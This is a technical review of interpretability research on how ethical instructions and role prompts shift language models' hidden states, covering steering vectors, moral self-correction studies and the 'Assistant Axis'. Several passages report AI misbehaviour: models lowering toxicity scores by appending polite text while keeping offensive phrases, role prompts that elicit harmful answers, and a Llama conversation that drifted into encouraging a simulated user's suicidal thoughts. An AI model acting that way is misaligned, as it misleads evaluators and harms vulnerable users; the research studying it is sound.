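A model's answers to moral questions can change a great deal for reasons other than an ethical instruction, so researchers need to know how much they vary before crediting the instruction with a change. An earlier paper reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o to the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the test with several wordings and found that GPT-4o had been refusing to give advice because the prompt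 asked "Should I…?", not taking a deontological position. When the prompt asked whether the act was morally permissible, all four models in the test gave mostly utilitarian answers.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on everyday dilemmas from Reddit, changing how the dilemmas were presented without adding any moral evidence. Superficial edits had little effect on whom the models blamed. Telling the story from another person's point of view had a larger effect, as did changing the format, such as asking for the verdict before the explanation.

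Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged that they had not systematically varied their wording. Their 84% reduction on BBQ is too large to dismiss as noise, but it comes from one instruction and one way of asking for written reasoning. Smaller effects, such as the 3-point gap in the law-school test, could easily depend on how the question was phrased.

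## How a moral instruction travels through the network

The experiments on ethical instructions compare a model's input text with its output text. In an open model, researchers can also read and change the numbers computed at each of the network's dozens of layers. This lets them trace how an instruction affects those numbers and ask whether it alters what the network computes about right and wrong or only the wording of the answer.

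### From the instruction to the next token

Suppose the prompt is "Please avoid stereotypes. The nurse told the surgeon that", and the model is choosing the next word. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the instruction's hidden states are the same whatever sentence follows it. The instruction influences the output when later tokens attend to it directly, or to other tokens that have already attended to it. Each layer has several attention heads, which weight the earlier positions differently and copy different information from them. GPT-J has 16 heads in each of its 28 layers, or 448 in all.

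Each layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the residual stream. If one head gives "avoid stereotypes" a high relevance score, it adds information computed from those words to the stream, which later layers take as input.

After the last layer, the model compares the final hidden state x with a stored vector u for every token in the vocabulary. For any two tokens, the result is

log [p(they) / p(she)] = (u_they − u_she) · x + constant

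where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. If the instruction adds a vector v to the final hidden state, the log-odds of "they" against "she" change by (u_they − u_she) · v. If that product is 2.48, "they" becomes twelve times as likely relative to "she". Most directions barely affect this product, so a large change in the hidden state may do nothing to the choice of pronoun, while a small one in the right direction may decide it.

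### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that carry a task from the prompt to the answer. They used base models and prompts made of solved examples, such as pairs of words with opposite meanings, without naming the task. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the model on many such prompts and record each head's average output at the last token.
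2. Run it on prompts with the answers shuffled, which no longer show what the task is.
3. While it processes a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the right answer gains in probability.

A few heads mattered much more than the rest. In GPT-J, the researchers took the top ten and added up their average outputs for a task to get what they call a function vector. They then added this vector to the hidden state about a third of the way through the network while the model processed either a shuffled prompt or one with no examples.

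| Model | Shuffled examples | With function vector | No examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These accuracies are averages over six tasks, counting only questions the model got right when it had ten proper examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After the prompt "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced the opposite of x 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

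A vector of a few thousand numbers cannot contain a dictionary of antonyms, so the knowledge must come from the weights. Todd and colleagues also found that the vector had much less effect when they added it in late layers, which suggests that the layers after that point carry out the task. This is about the most direct evidence anyone has of selection inside a network, at least for simple tasks.

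*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that function vectors tend to be effective only at particular tokens, such as the colon just before an answer. It also reports unsuccessful attempts to use them to induce tasks without examples in Gemma 3 models.

An ethical instruction contains no examples, so vectors taken from written instructions are a closer comparison than vectors taken from examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city" on about 50 simple datasets. When the prompt contained no instruction, adding the vector raised accuracy in the best models from below 20% to above 50%. The 20 most influential attention heads for instructions and the 20 for examples had only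 7 in common in Llama 3.2 3B and only 4 in Llama 3.1 8B. Influence was also spread more thinly across heads for instructions than for examples.

Instruction vectors worked better in post-trained models. When Davidson and colleagues took a vector from a post-trained model and added it to the corresponding base model, three of the base models did nearly as well as their post-trained versions, although the Llama 3.2 models gained little or nothing. This may mean that those three base models could already do the tasks, and that post-training mainly improved how they turn an instruction into a representation of the task. But the tasks were things like naming capitals, and a vector for "be fair" might behave differently.

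### Similar scores, different geometry

*The Geometry of Prompting* (Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues, 2025) examined how a model's hidden states for different inputs are arranged under several prompting methods. The methods performed similarly but worked through distinct mechanisms. If this is also true of ethical prompts, a model might get the same bias score with a written request for fairness as with a set of fair examples, but fail on different questions.

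Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, asked how complicated the change from one prompt to another is. They gave a model the same text with two different questions, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?", and read the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. They did this for many texts, in three language models and three models that also process images. Then they looked for a single formula that turns the hidden states under one question into those under the other, for texts they had not used to fit it. They tried formulas with increasing freedom:

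- add the same vector to every hidden state
- also rotate or reflect all of them and scale them together
- also stretch each axis by a different amount
- apply any matrix and add a vector, which is an affine map
- apply a small neural network

Adding the same vector to every point explained the largest share of the change, especially in early layers, and moved the answers a good way towards those under the second question. But it cannot regroup the texts, because it preserves the distances between points. Texts that clustered by topic still cluster by topic. The affine map nearly reproduced the grouping by emotion, and the neural network improved on it only a little.

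Cheng and Kriegeskorte did not test moral prompts, but the distinction matters for such prompts. A constant shift might be enough to make a model more cautious in general. Answering BBQ questions fairly requires more, because the model has to say "unknown" when the story leaves the question open and name the grandson when the story answers it. Either the shift has to depend on the story, or later layers have to respond differently to the same shift depending on the story.

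### Writing a prompt as a change in weights

A prompt leaves the weights alone, but its effect can always be described as if it had changed them. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove this for an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network whose first weight matrix is W. Let a be the attention output at some token without the instruction and a′ the output with it. The feed-forward network computes Wa in one case and Wa′ in the other. To get Wa′ without the instruction, one needs a change ΔW such that (W + ΔW)a = Wa′. The smallest one is

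ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying ΔW by a gives W(a′ − a), because aᵀa equals ‖a‖², and adding Wa gives Wa′.

For example, let W be the two-by-two identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, and let a = (1, 0) and a′ = (1, 1). The formula gives a matrix with a single 1 in its lower-left corner and zeros elsewhere. Adding it to W turns (1, 0) into (1, 1), as required. The change has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of one row, and it has no effect on any vector at right angles to a.

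Dherin and colleagues describe this update as a different calculation with the same result. The computer never carries it out. The update also changes from one token to the next, because a and a′ change.

Later work adds features of real transformers that this simple proof leaves out. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to any token position and to more realistic layers. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) tests the result on Gemma 3. With the prompt removed and the computed weight changes applied, the model gave each possible next token almost exactly the same score as it had with the prompt, and generated identical text. Mazzawi and Wunder (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, derive a way to condense these token-by-token changes into fixed, reusable vectors and matrices,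 and offer this as an explanation of why steering vectors work.

The equivalence doesn't show that a prompt trains the model even a little, because it holds for any prompt and any weights. A string of gibberish fed to an untrained network also has an exact ΔW. Dherin and colleagues show that the changes from successive tokens can be written as gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights in training, but they point out that the same is true of any series of additions. But in one special case, with simplified attention and hand-picked weights, they find that a list of solved examples has exactly the effect of one training step on those examples. "Please avoid stereotypes" contains no solved examples, so we can infer little about it from this case.

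### Measuring the shift from a moral instruction

*Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) measures how moral instructions change hidden states in six post-trained models with 2.6 to 7 billion weights: two versions of Zephyr 7B, two sizes of Qwen2.5, Mistral 7B and LFM2 2.6B.

In the detoxification and toxification tasks, a model completed the opening of a sentence, then revised its completion four times to make it less or more toxic. In the moralisation and immoralisation tasks, it wrote an action for a character in a short story, then revised it once so that the action observed or violated a social norm. Each of the four tasks had 500 openings. The strong form of each instruction had two sentences, and the weak form kept only the first. The neutral control was an instruction to make the text more concise.

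Two automatic classifiers scored toxicity from 0 to 1. A third estimated the probability that an action observes the norm, which the researchers call the moral score. The table gives scores before and after one round of revision, using the strong instruction for detoxification.

| Model | Toxicity, detoxify | Toxicity, toxify (strong) | Toxicity, toxify (weak) | Moral score, immoralise (strong) | Moral score, immoralise (weak) |
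|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2 2.6B | 0.633 → 0.364 | 0.025 → 0.877 | 0.024 → 0.234 | 0.863 → 0.024 | 0.850 → 0.044 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.268 → 0.072 | 0.022 → 0.729 | 0.023 → 0.210 | 0.909 → 0.010 | 0.923 → 0.054 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.650 → 0.244 | 0.035 → 0.840 | 0.034 → 0.185 | 0.886 → 0.026 | 0.870 → 0.104 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.573 → 0.191 | 0.017 → 0.778 | 0.017 → 0.116 | 0.877 → 0.086 | 0.867 → 0.147 |
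| Zephyr 7B alpha | 0.222 → 0.062 | 0.024 → 0.711 | 0.020 → 0.085 | 0.851 → 0.046 | 0.854 → 0.112 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | 0.238 → 0.105 | 0.018 → 0.601 | 0.020 → 0.085 | 0.869 → 0.030 | 0.856 → 0.083 |

Every model moved in the requested direction on every task. Most of the change came in the first round. For example, Qwen2.5 7B's score fell from 0.573 to 0.191 in the first round, and three more rounds lowered it only to 0.154. The strong moralising instruction raised moral scores to about 0.99 in all six models, though the scores had started at 0.85 or above.

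The two negative instructions still had an effect when weakened, although Lee and colleagues write that weakening them eliminates their impact. The weak toxifying instruction raised toxicity much less than the strong one, but still about sevenfold in Qwen2.5 7B. The weak immoralising instruction had nearly as much effect as the strong one, lowering the same model's moral score from 0.867 to 0.147. Weakening may have mattered more for toxification because of the sentence that the weak form drops. In the toxifying instruction, that sentence is an order to include hate speech, personal attacks or profanity, which is what a toxicity classifier detects, whereas in the immoralising instruction it mostly rephrases the first sentence.

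Some of the scores also need careful interpretation. The moral classifier was right only 82% to 85% of the time on test stories, so a score of 0.99 means an action looks very much like the norm-observing examples the classifier learned from. The strong toxifying instruction made the text less fluent as well as more toxic. Qwen2.5 7B's fluency score, assigned by another language model, dropped from 8.97 to 5.20.

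To measure the prompt-induced shift, Lee and colleagues took the average hidden state over the tokens of the revised response and subtracted the average over the tokens of the first response. At a given layer,

shift = (1/|a₁|) Σ xᵢ(a₁) − (1/|a₀|) Σ xᵢ(a₀)

where a₀ is the first response, a₁ is the revised one, |a| is the number of tokens in a response, and xᵢ(a) is the hidden state at its i-th token. The model processes each response with the whole conversation before it, so the hidden states for a₁ also reflect the instruction.

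They compared this shift with steering vectors computed independently of the instruction. For toxicity, they averaged hidden states over 4,000 non-toxic openings and subtracted the average over 4,000 toxic ones. For morality, they used 512 pairs of stories in which the same character in the same situation acts well in one story and badly in the other. They measured agreement with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

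In nearly all layers, the shifts from detoxifying and moralising instructions pointed towards the benign side of the steering vector, and those from the opposite instructions pointed away from it. The agreement was strongest in the last layers. It also held when the researchers built the steering vectors from other datasets, using online comments from Jigsaw for toxicity and everyday moral judgements from ETHICS for morality.

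Random directions gave an average similarity of about 0.001, but this is a weak comparison. Mistral 7B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, and in a space that large, a random direction typically has a similarity of about 0.016, positive or negative, to any other direction. Lee and colleagues averaged over 100 random directions, so the positive and negative values mostly cancelled out. The request for conciseness is a better control because it also makes the model rewrite its text, and it produced less alignment than the moral instructions.

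### Does the shift explain the behaviour?

Alignment alone is weak evidence because the two averages come from different texts. Suppose a model replaces an insult with a polite remark. Its hidden states for the two texts will differ whatever caused the change, because they partly represent the text itself. A steering vector built from toxic and non-toxic sentences would align with that difference even if a person had made the edit. Using another dataset doesn't remove the problem, because toxic comments also differ from polite ones in their words. To isolate the instruction's effect, one could feed the model the same revised text with and without the instruction before it.

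Lee and colleagues answer this in part with an injection test. They averaged the shift over 200 separate prompts and added it to the hidden states while the model processed the original request, with no instruction to revise anything. The change at each token of the prompt was

x ← x + α · r · shift / ‖shift‖

where r is the typical length of a hidden state at that layer, so α sets the size of the addition as a fraction of that length. This changed behaviour in the expected direction. On detoxification, injecting the shift beat the strong written instruction in all six models, and on toxification in five of the six. On immoralisation, it was more effective than the ordinary steering vector in five of the six.

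The shift therefore captures a direction that affects behaviour. But the comparison with prompting gives the injection an advantage, because the researchers tried many layers and strengths and reported the best result for each model, whereas they tested only one strong wording of the written instruction. The test doesn't show whether the instruction itself works through this direction. A steering vector built from polite and insulting sentences can also make a model polite without any instruction. Testing whether the instruction uses this direction would require keeping the instruction in the prompt, removing the direction from the hidden states, and checking whether the model still revises its text.

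Cheng and Kriegeskorte's method would help here because they read the hidden state before the model writes anything. If "be respectful" replaced their question about emotion, any difference in the hidden state could not come from the response. Lee and colleagues also did not test a base model, so the direction might come from pretraining, post-training or both.

*Steer Like the LLM* takes the next step and trains an intervention to imitate a prompt. Most steering methods add a vector with the same strength at every token. The paper argues that prompts don't work like this, and its method, called Prompt Steering Replacement, estimates a separate strength for each position:

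constant steering: xᵢ + αv  
imitating a prompt: xᵢ + αᵢv

The method consistently did better than constant steering at giving models personas and getting them to follow instructions, and it came close to or exceeded prompting. This is consistent with the instruction traveling through attention, where each token draws on it to a different degree. So far the method imitates only single instructions, not whole system prompts.

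### Is moral self-correction superficial?

A group led by Guangliang Liu has argued in several papers that the improvement is more superficial than it looks. In the first, *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) tested Mistral 7B on BBQ, on pronouns and on toxic sentence openings. They trained a linear probe to recognise toxicity and measured how close the model's hidden states came to it, on a scale from 0 to 2. From layer 23 onwards the instructions made a visible but small difference, with values ranging from about 1.03 at worst to about 0.98 at best.

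The researchers also read 300 sets of responses. In 87% of them, the model added harmless text and left the offensive phrase in place. In one example, the model wrote that the goalkeeper Hope Solo had been suspended for calling opponents "a bunch of cowards". When asked to remove toxicity, it kept the sentence and added that many people had found the remark insensitive. The researchers concluded that the model finds a shortcut to moral-looking output without recognising what is wrong with the text.

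The example is less damning because the news story is about the insult. But the pattern shows how an average toxicity score can fall while the toxic words stay. In Lee and colleagues' own illustration, which is somewhat similar, the model had to complete an opening about punching someone. Its revision still begins with the punch, but the toxicity score fell from 0.98 to 0.001.

The hidden-state evidence from Liu and colleagues does not contradict the clear alignment that Lee and colleagues found, because the two groups measured different things. Liu and colleagues compared the whole hidden state with a moral direction. Lee and colleagues first subtracted one average hidden state from another, which removes what they have in common, such as grammar and topic, and then examined the direction of the remainder.

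A made-up example shows how both results can be true. A hidden state of length 100 is at right angles to the moral direction, and an instruction adds 5 units along that direction. The similarity between the whole state and the moral direction rises from 0 to 0.05, about the size of the gap that Liu and colleagues call slight, while the similarity between the shift and the moral direction is 1. Whether 5 units are enough to change the answer depends on what the later layers do with them.

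Liu and colleagues' other results suggest that small differences do matter. They trained a classifier on pairs of instructions to predict, from the hidden states alone, whether the second instruction would fix an answer the model got wrong under the first. It was right 88% to 98% of the time. When they put the correct answer into the instruction, the model scored perfectly on the pronoun test, yet its hidden states still showed plenty of bias by their measure. A model can evidently give unbiased answers without its hidden states moving far from those of the biased statements they used for comparison.

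Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim in the title of their paper, *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*. They tested whether models that correct themselves can also tell good responses from bad ones, using Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and a DeepSeek model with 8 billion weights. On BBQ, the model had to name the group that a question stereotypes, and Mistral did this worse after self-correction for four of six kinds of bias. On toxicity, the model had to pick the less toxic of two of its own responses. Self-correction helped, but Mistral still picked correctly less often than it had succeeded in making its text less toxic.

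So a model can improve its output even when it can't identify which version is better. The 2021 experiments found the reverse, with models that often recognised toxic text but did not follow ethical advice. Recognising a problem and avoiding it seem to be partly separate abilities. BBQ separates them by design, because a model can answer "unknown" without identifying who the stereotype is about.

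Liu, Qi and colleagues also gave the models written feedback from a stronger model. On the toxicity task, removing this feedback from Mistral's input did not change their hidden-state measure, and they took this as strong evidence that the model works by superficial word association. But the output's toxicity was 0.053 without correction, 0.043 with a plain instruction and 0.022 with feedback. Since feedback about halved toxicity compared with the plain instruction but did not change the measure, the measure probably misses part of what the model does.

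The word "innate" is also a problem. The researchers conclude that pretraining did not supply the ability, but they did not compare any model before and after post-training. Their results show that the ability is uneven, which could be true wherever it came from.

In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) asked why a model's performance stops changing under repeated correction. They used a version of Zephyr 7B with instruction tuning only. Its multiple-choice answers stopped improving after the first round, and toxicity levelled off after about six rounds on average. Over the same rounds, the model became less uncertain, in the sense that its possible responses differed less in meaning.

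Their explanation uses the same sum over latent concepts as Xie and colleagues, but with only two concepts, moral and immoral. Each moral instruction makes the moral concept more probable, until its probability can barely rise further. The researchers describe this state as irreversible as long as the instructions stay moral. But when they inserted an immoral instruction in rounds 2, 5 and 8, the hidden states immediately moved towards toxicity, regardless of the earlier instructions. In a Bayesian model with accumulated evidence, one contrary sentence should not cause such a shift so easily. The result looks more like the model following its latest instruction than relying on a settled inference about the speaker.

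The researchers used the change in hidden states to predict whether uncertainty would fall between two rounds, and they were right 83% of the time. This shows that the two move together, but both could change because the text becomes milder and more repetitive.

The same paper suggests that the ability comes from pretraining. The training data may have included exchanges in which someone asks for a correction and gets one, and a self-correction prompt may resemble them closely enough to produce the same kind of reply. The paper treats this explanation as support for the superficial hypothesis, but it is also very close to the selection view and is in tension with the claim that pretraining did not supply the ability. The 2024 paper on hidden states likewise holds that an instruction only opens a "conditional probability path" to moral output, which is all that any instruction does on the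 selection view.

The disagreement is about how much the model has to understand. Lee and colleagues have good evidence that a direction related to morality can change behaviour. Liu and colleagues have good evidence that models often improve a text without removing or recognising what was wrong with it. Both findings can hold for the same model, but they would matter in different situations. For example, a model that adds polite sentences will score well on a toxicity classifier but will be a poor editor.

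### An audit of Llama 3.1 8B

All these studies start with a chosen moral direction. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, instead looked at which individual neurons (single units in the feed-forward layers) respond most strongly to moral questions. They used Transluce, a platform that supplies an AI-written description of what each neuron responds to. They counted a neuron as ethics-related if its description contained words such as "moral", "fairness" or "harm", unless they had excluded it as a false match.

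The study used 54 prompts. Seventeen were classic dilemmas, policy questions and questions about ethics itself, and six put the model in a professional role, such as a doctor or a mayor. The other 31 were versions of the trolley problem with five lives against one. Fifteen of these varied the way to save the five, from pulling a lever to bribing a bystander, and sixteen kept the lever and changed who the people were.

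Ethics-related neurons made up 5% to 6% of the active neurons in every group of prompts, but their rank by activation strength differed. The first ethics-related neuron typically ranked third in the trolley prompts and ninth in the other prompts. This is a little surprising, because the role-play prompts explicitly name ethical theories. Dasdan and colleagues suggest that a concrete choice about harming people may raise these neurons' rank more than moral vocabulary does.

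They also noticed neurons whose descriptions matched details of the setting, such as the machinery for diverting the trolley. This led them to hypothesize frame-conditioned moral computation, in which a prompt's surface wording determines which features dominate, and the model then answers within that frame. If the hypothesis is right, changing a lever to a bribe in the prompt could change the model's verdict even where the difference is morally irrelevant.

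The study can't yet show this, for several reasons:

- The researchers kept one response per prompt, so they cannot separate the effect of a prompt from chance.
- An AI system wrote the neuron descriptions, and nobody checked them on these prompts.
- The data mix neurons that responded to the prompt with neurons that responded to the model's own reply. A reply that discusses ethics could push ethics-related neurons up the list after the model has already settled on an answer.
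- The neuron data and the verdicts come from different runs of the same prompt.
- The researchers did not switch any neurons off or on.

The model recommended acting to save the five in 19 of the 31 trolley responses, recommended against it in one, and gave no definite recommendation in 11. It also expressed less confidence in its answers to several of the versions that specified who the people were.

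Dasdan and colleagues point out that a small share of ethics-related neurons doesn't mean that ethics plays a small part. A network can spread a moral judgement over many neurons whose descriptions mention medicine, law or family. To find out which neurons matter, researchers would need to intervene as Todd and colleagues did with attention heads, replacing the activity of the lever neurons and checking whether the verdict changes.

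## What a role prompt changes inside the network

Researchers studying role prompts collect hidden states under many roles and look for the directions in which those states differ most. Studies of moral instructions usually pick one direction in hidden-state space and test whether the instruction moves the model along it. Roles are harder to study this way because a pirate and a head nurse differ from the default assistant in different respects.

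### A map of roles

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) mapped 275 roles, from gamers and lawyers to oracles and hives, in three post-trained models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each role, each model answered the same 240 questions under five different system prompts, giving 1,200 answers. The questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work, were meant to draw different answers from different characters.

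A second language model judged whether each answer played the role fully, partly (the model still called itself an AI) or not at all. The researchers discarded the answers that didn't play the role at all, then averaged the middle-layer hidden states over the tokens of the remaining answers to get a vector for the role. They computed separate vectors for full and partial performances, which gave each model between 377 and 463 vectors.

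Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. Hidden states in these models have thousands of dimensions, but 4 to 19 of these components accounted for 70% of the variance between roles. In ordinary chats, the components accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variance in hidden states. The rest probably reflects the text's topic and sentence structure.

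The first component was almost the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and leviathans lay towards one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards the other. The researchers also placed the model's default answers on the map, and these fell at the very edge of the first component, beside the consultants. On the other components they fell somewhere in the middle. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as

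axis = (average hidden state of the default Assistant) − (average vector of the fully played roles)

Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model.

### Moving along the axis

Adding a multiple of the axis to the hidden states changes how completely a model takes on a role. Given the prompt "You are a debugger," Qwen still gave its own name when asked. When steered away from the Assistant, it answered as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. In the role of an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Llama invented human and nonhuman identities about equally often, while Gemma invented nonhuman ones more often. With very strong steering, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose.

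Steering towards the Assistant has the opposite effect. Without steering, prompts that assign the model a character likely to help with harmful requests produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same requests without a role. Steering lowered the rate significantly, mostly because the model stayed on topic but gave harmless advice.

Constant steering also affects conversations that were going well, so Lu and colleagues devised activation capping, which acts only when the hidden state h has moved too far from the Assistant:

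h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is a threshold. If h·v is 5 and τ is 4, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If h·v is 1, the minimum is −3, and the formula adds 3v, which raises h·v to 4. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four ability tests. The researchers picked the layers and threshold that did best on these measures, so the result probably somewhat overstates how well capping works.

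In terms of the persona selection model, the axis seems to roughly measure how much weight the Assistant persona still has, but not whether the persona replacing it is good or bad. Angels and demons are about equally far from the Assistant on this axis, but a model playing a demon gives more harmful answers.

### The axis in base models

In one of two tests on base models, Lu and colleagues fed the base version of Gemma the answers that post-trained Gemma had written in its various roles, and found nearly identical components. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a bard's answers use different words from a consultant's, and any competent network that processes both will represent the difference.

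In the other, more informative test, the researchers added the axis from the post-trained models to two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, while the models completed openings such as "My job is to". The base models steered towards the Assistant more often described supportive jobs, such as therapist or consultant, and less often described a spiritual or religious purpose. After "I would describe myself as", they listed more traits like "friendly" and "kind".

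So the direction already represents a helpful human before post-training. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant mostly inherits from such characters and that post-training later adds facts such as being an AI. As with moral steering, though, this doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction to choose a speaker.

### Drift in long conversations

The researchers tested whether models leave the Assistant's region without being asked to. They had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the Assistant when discussing coding and writing, but all three moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or questioned the model about its own awareness. In one conversation, Llama ended up encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

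The model's position on the axis seems to depend mainly on what the user has just written, rather than on a slow drift. The content of the user's latest message predicted where the next answer would fall (R² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction) but barely predicted the change from the previous answer (R² of 0.10). Users in the therapy conversations probably wrote more emotional messages as they went on, which could make the model appear to drift. Liu and colleagues saw something similar when a single immoral instruction undid several rounds of moral ones.

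### The main direction depends on the roles

The first component depends on which roles are compared, and nobody has a representative sample of roles. Lu and colleagues used a list generated by a language model, which included many fantastical characters. *The Granularity Axis* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used 75 roles at five social scales, from a worried parent to the president of the World Bank. In Qwen3-8B, the first component accounted for 53% of the variance between these roles and almost matched the direction from small scale to large (cosine similarity 0.97). That direction's similarity to the Assistant Axis was only 0.23 in Qwen3-8B and 0.35 in Llama 3.1 8B.

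The same study includes the control that the work on moral instructions lacked. Qin and colleagues fed the models identical text after every role prompt. Ranking the roles by their hidden states still gave nearly the right order of scale, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.96. A role prompt evidently changes how the network processes text, even text that the model did not write in that role.

However, the trace was faint by the time the models read the identical text. In a related test that controlled for emotional tone and formality, social scale accounted for 94% of the remaining variation in Qwen and 74% in Llama at the end of the role prompt, but only 4% and 15% while they read that text. Much of what a role vector contains may therefore come from the wording of the answers.

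### Single traits and the empathy study

For a single trait, such as sycophancy, researchers often use a persona vector, a kind of steering vector from Runjin Chen and colleagues' *Persona Vectors* (2025). They build it from answers to the same questions under two sets of prompts, one asking for the trait and the other for its opposite. They can also monitor the trait by measuring how far an answer lies along the vector. Lu and colleagues built vectors for 240 traits in a similar way and again found a first component with Assistant-like traits (calm, methodical, conscientious) at one end and flippant, bitter and mercurial ones at the other.

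If a role were a bundle of such traits, one could describe "you are a cynical person" as a decrease along the empathy direction and shifts along a few others. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They divided empathy into expressing warmth, showing understanding and asking questions, and built a steering vector for each part from 100 replies that had it and 100 that did not.

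All three vectors worked at layer 15, but their effects were not independent. Steering Llama to ask more questions raised its questioning score by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 2 and lowered its warmth score by 0.23. A method that treats the traits as independent would not account for this side effect.

Then they compared ten personas with the plain prompt "You are a person." The cynical person's warmth score was lower by 0.55 in Llama, 0.74 in Qwen and 0.39 in Mistral. For each persona, they took the average change in hidden states, d, and calculated how much of it lay within the three empathy directions:

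share = (length of the part of d within the three directions)² / (length of d)²

The average share of the squared shift was 2.6% to 3.1%. Five components explained 27% to 30% of the remainder, so it was not noise.

The 97% is a share of squared length, so the remaining 3%, which lies within the empathy directions, is about 17% as long as the whole shift. Three random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would typically capture less than 0.1% of the squared length. A role also changes vocabulary, subject matter and sentence length, so most of the shift should lie outside any three directions. The result still counts against treating a role as a movement along a few known traits. In Llama, for example, the persona "black person" got a lower warmth score than "person", and steering along the warmth direction raised both scores without making them equal.

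### How much of the Assistant remains

A role prompt might replace the Assistant with another speaker, or it might add a part that the Assistant plays. Averages over whole answers can't easily distinguish these possibilities, so *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from many thousands. Because only a few features are active at a time, each often corresponds to something a person can name, such as dogs or a childlike tone.

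Researchers studied Gemma 3 4B in three settings. The model answered emotional messages as itself, answered them in one of four roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), or wrote a story about a character with a given emotion. Filtering left between 108 and 225 features at each of three layers. The researchers turned each feature up and down and examined the effect on the output.

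At the middle layer, role-play shared 44 features with the default Assistant, while stories shared only 7. One feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of answers in every role, including the dog. Another, which makes a character describe itself as an artificial construct or a language model, was active in 47% to 99% of answers, depending on the role. Features for the Assistant's traits were almost never active in stories. Each role also added its own features, mostly in later layers, such as "hard work" for the janitor and "young child" for the dog.

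Two early features were active in most role-play and nearly all requested stories, but in fewer than 8% of the Assistant's answers. Danilov and colleagues consider these features part of an "Immersive Simulation Mode". When they suppressed the features, characters began to sound like the Assistant describing a character. One of the two was active in 23% of the Assistant's replies to messages expressing stress, which fits the drift that Lu and colleagues saw in therapy conversations.

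The comparison with stories is not quite fair. An upset user in role-play addresses the character directly, while the user in the story setting only asks for a story, so there are no feelings to validate, whoever is speaking. A fairer test would have a story character comfort someone in dialogue. The experiments also used few roles and answers of only 50 tokens. But random directions of similar strength never produced Assistant-like effects, and the main findings held in Llama 3.1 8B.

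### Does the model take on the role's beliefs?

A model playing Charles Darwin will say that light travels through the luminiferous aether, a substance physicists no longer believe exists. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) asked whether the model's hidden states then represent the statement as true. They trained linear probes on 800 true and 800 false statements and applied them to Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B as the models played 15 historical roles, ten of them real people.

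For each role, the researchers prepared 120 false statements that the person would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Both sets are false today, so a difference between them should come from the role. They induced the roles in several ways, from a system prompt to further training.

Given the system prompt, Llama identified itself as the character in 100% of its answers to questions about who it was. The prompt also lowered the probe's score for every kind of statement, true or false, though part of this drop may come from the chat format. At layer 30, the score fell by 0.91 for the character's false beliefs, by 1.88 for the rejected falsehoods and by 1.61 for truths accepted in the character's day.

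So the role has a measurable effect inside the network, and it appeared for all 15 characters at the later layer the researchers also examined. Relative to accepted truths, the character's errors look less false than before. But they still score close to other falsehoods, and the claim about the aether does not move into the region of true statements. In a variant without a system prompt, the researchers gave 32 biographical facts about the character to Llama, and some of the effect did not depend on the character. Facts from other people's lives produced about three-quarters of it, and encyclopedia facts produced more than a third.

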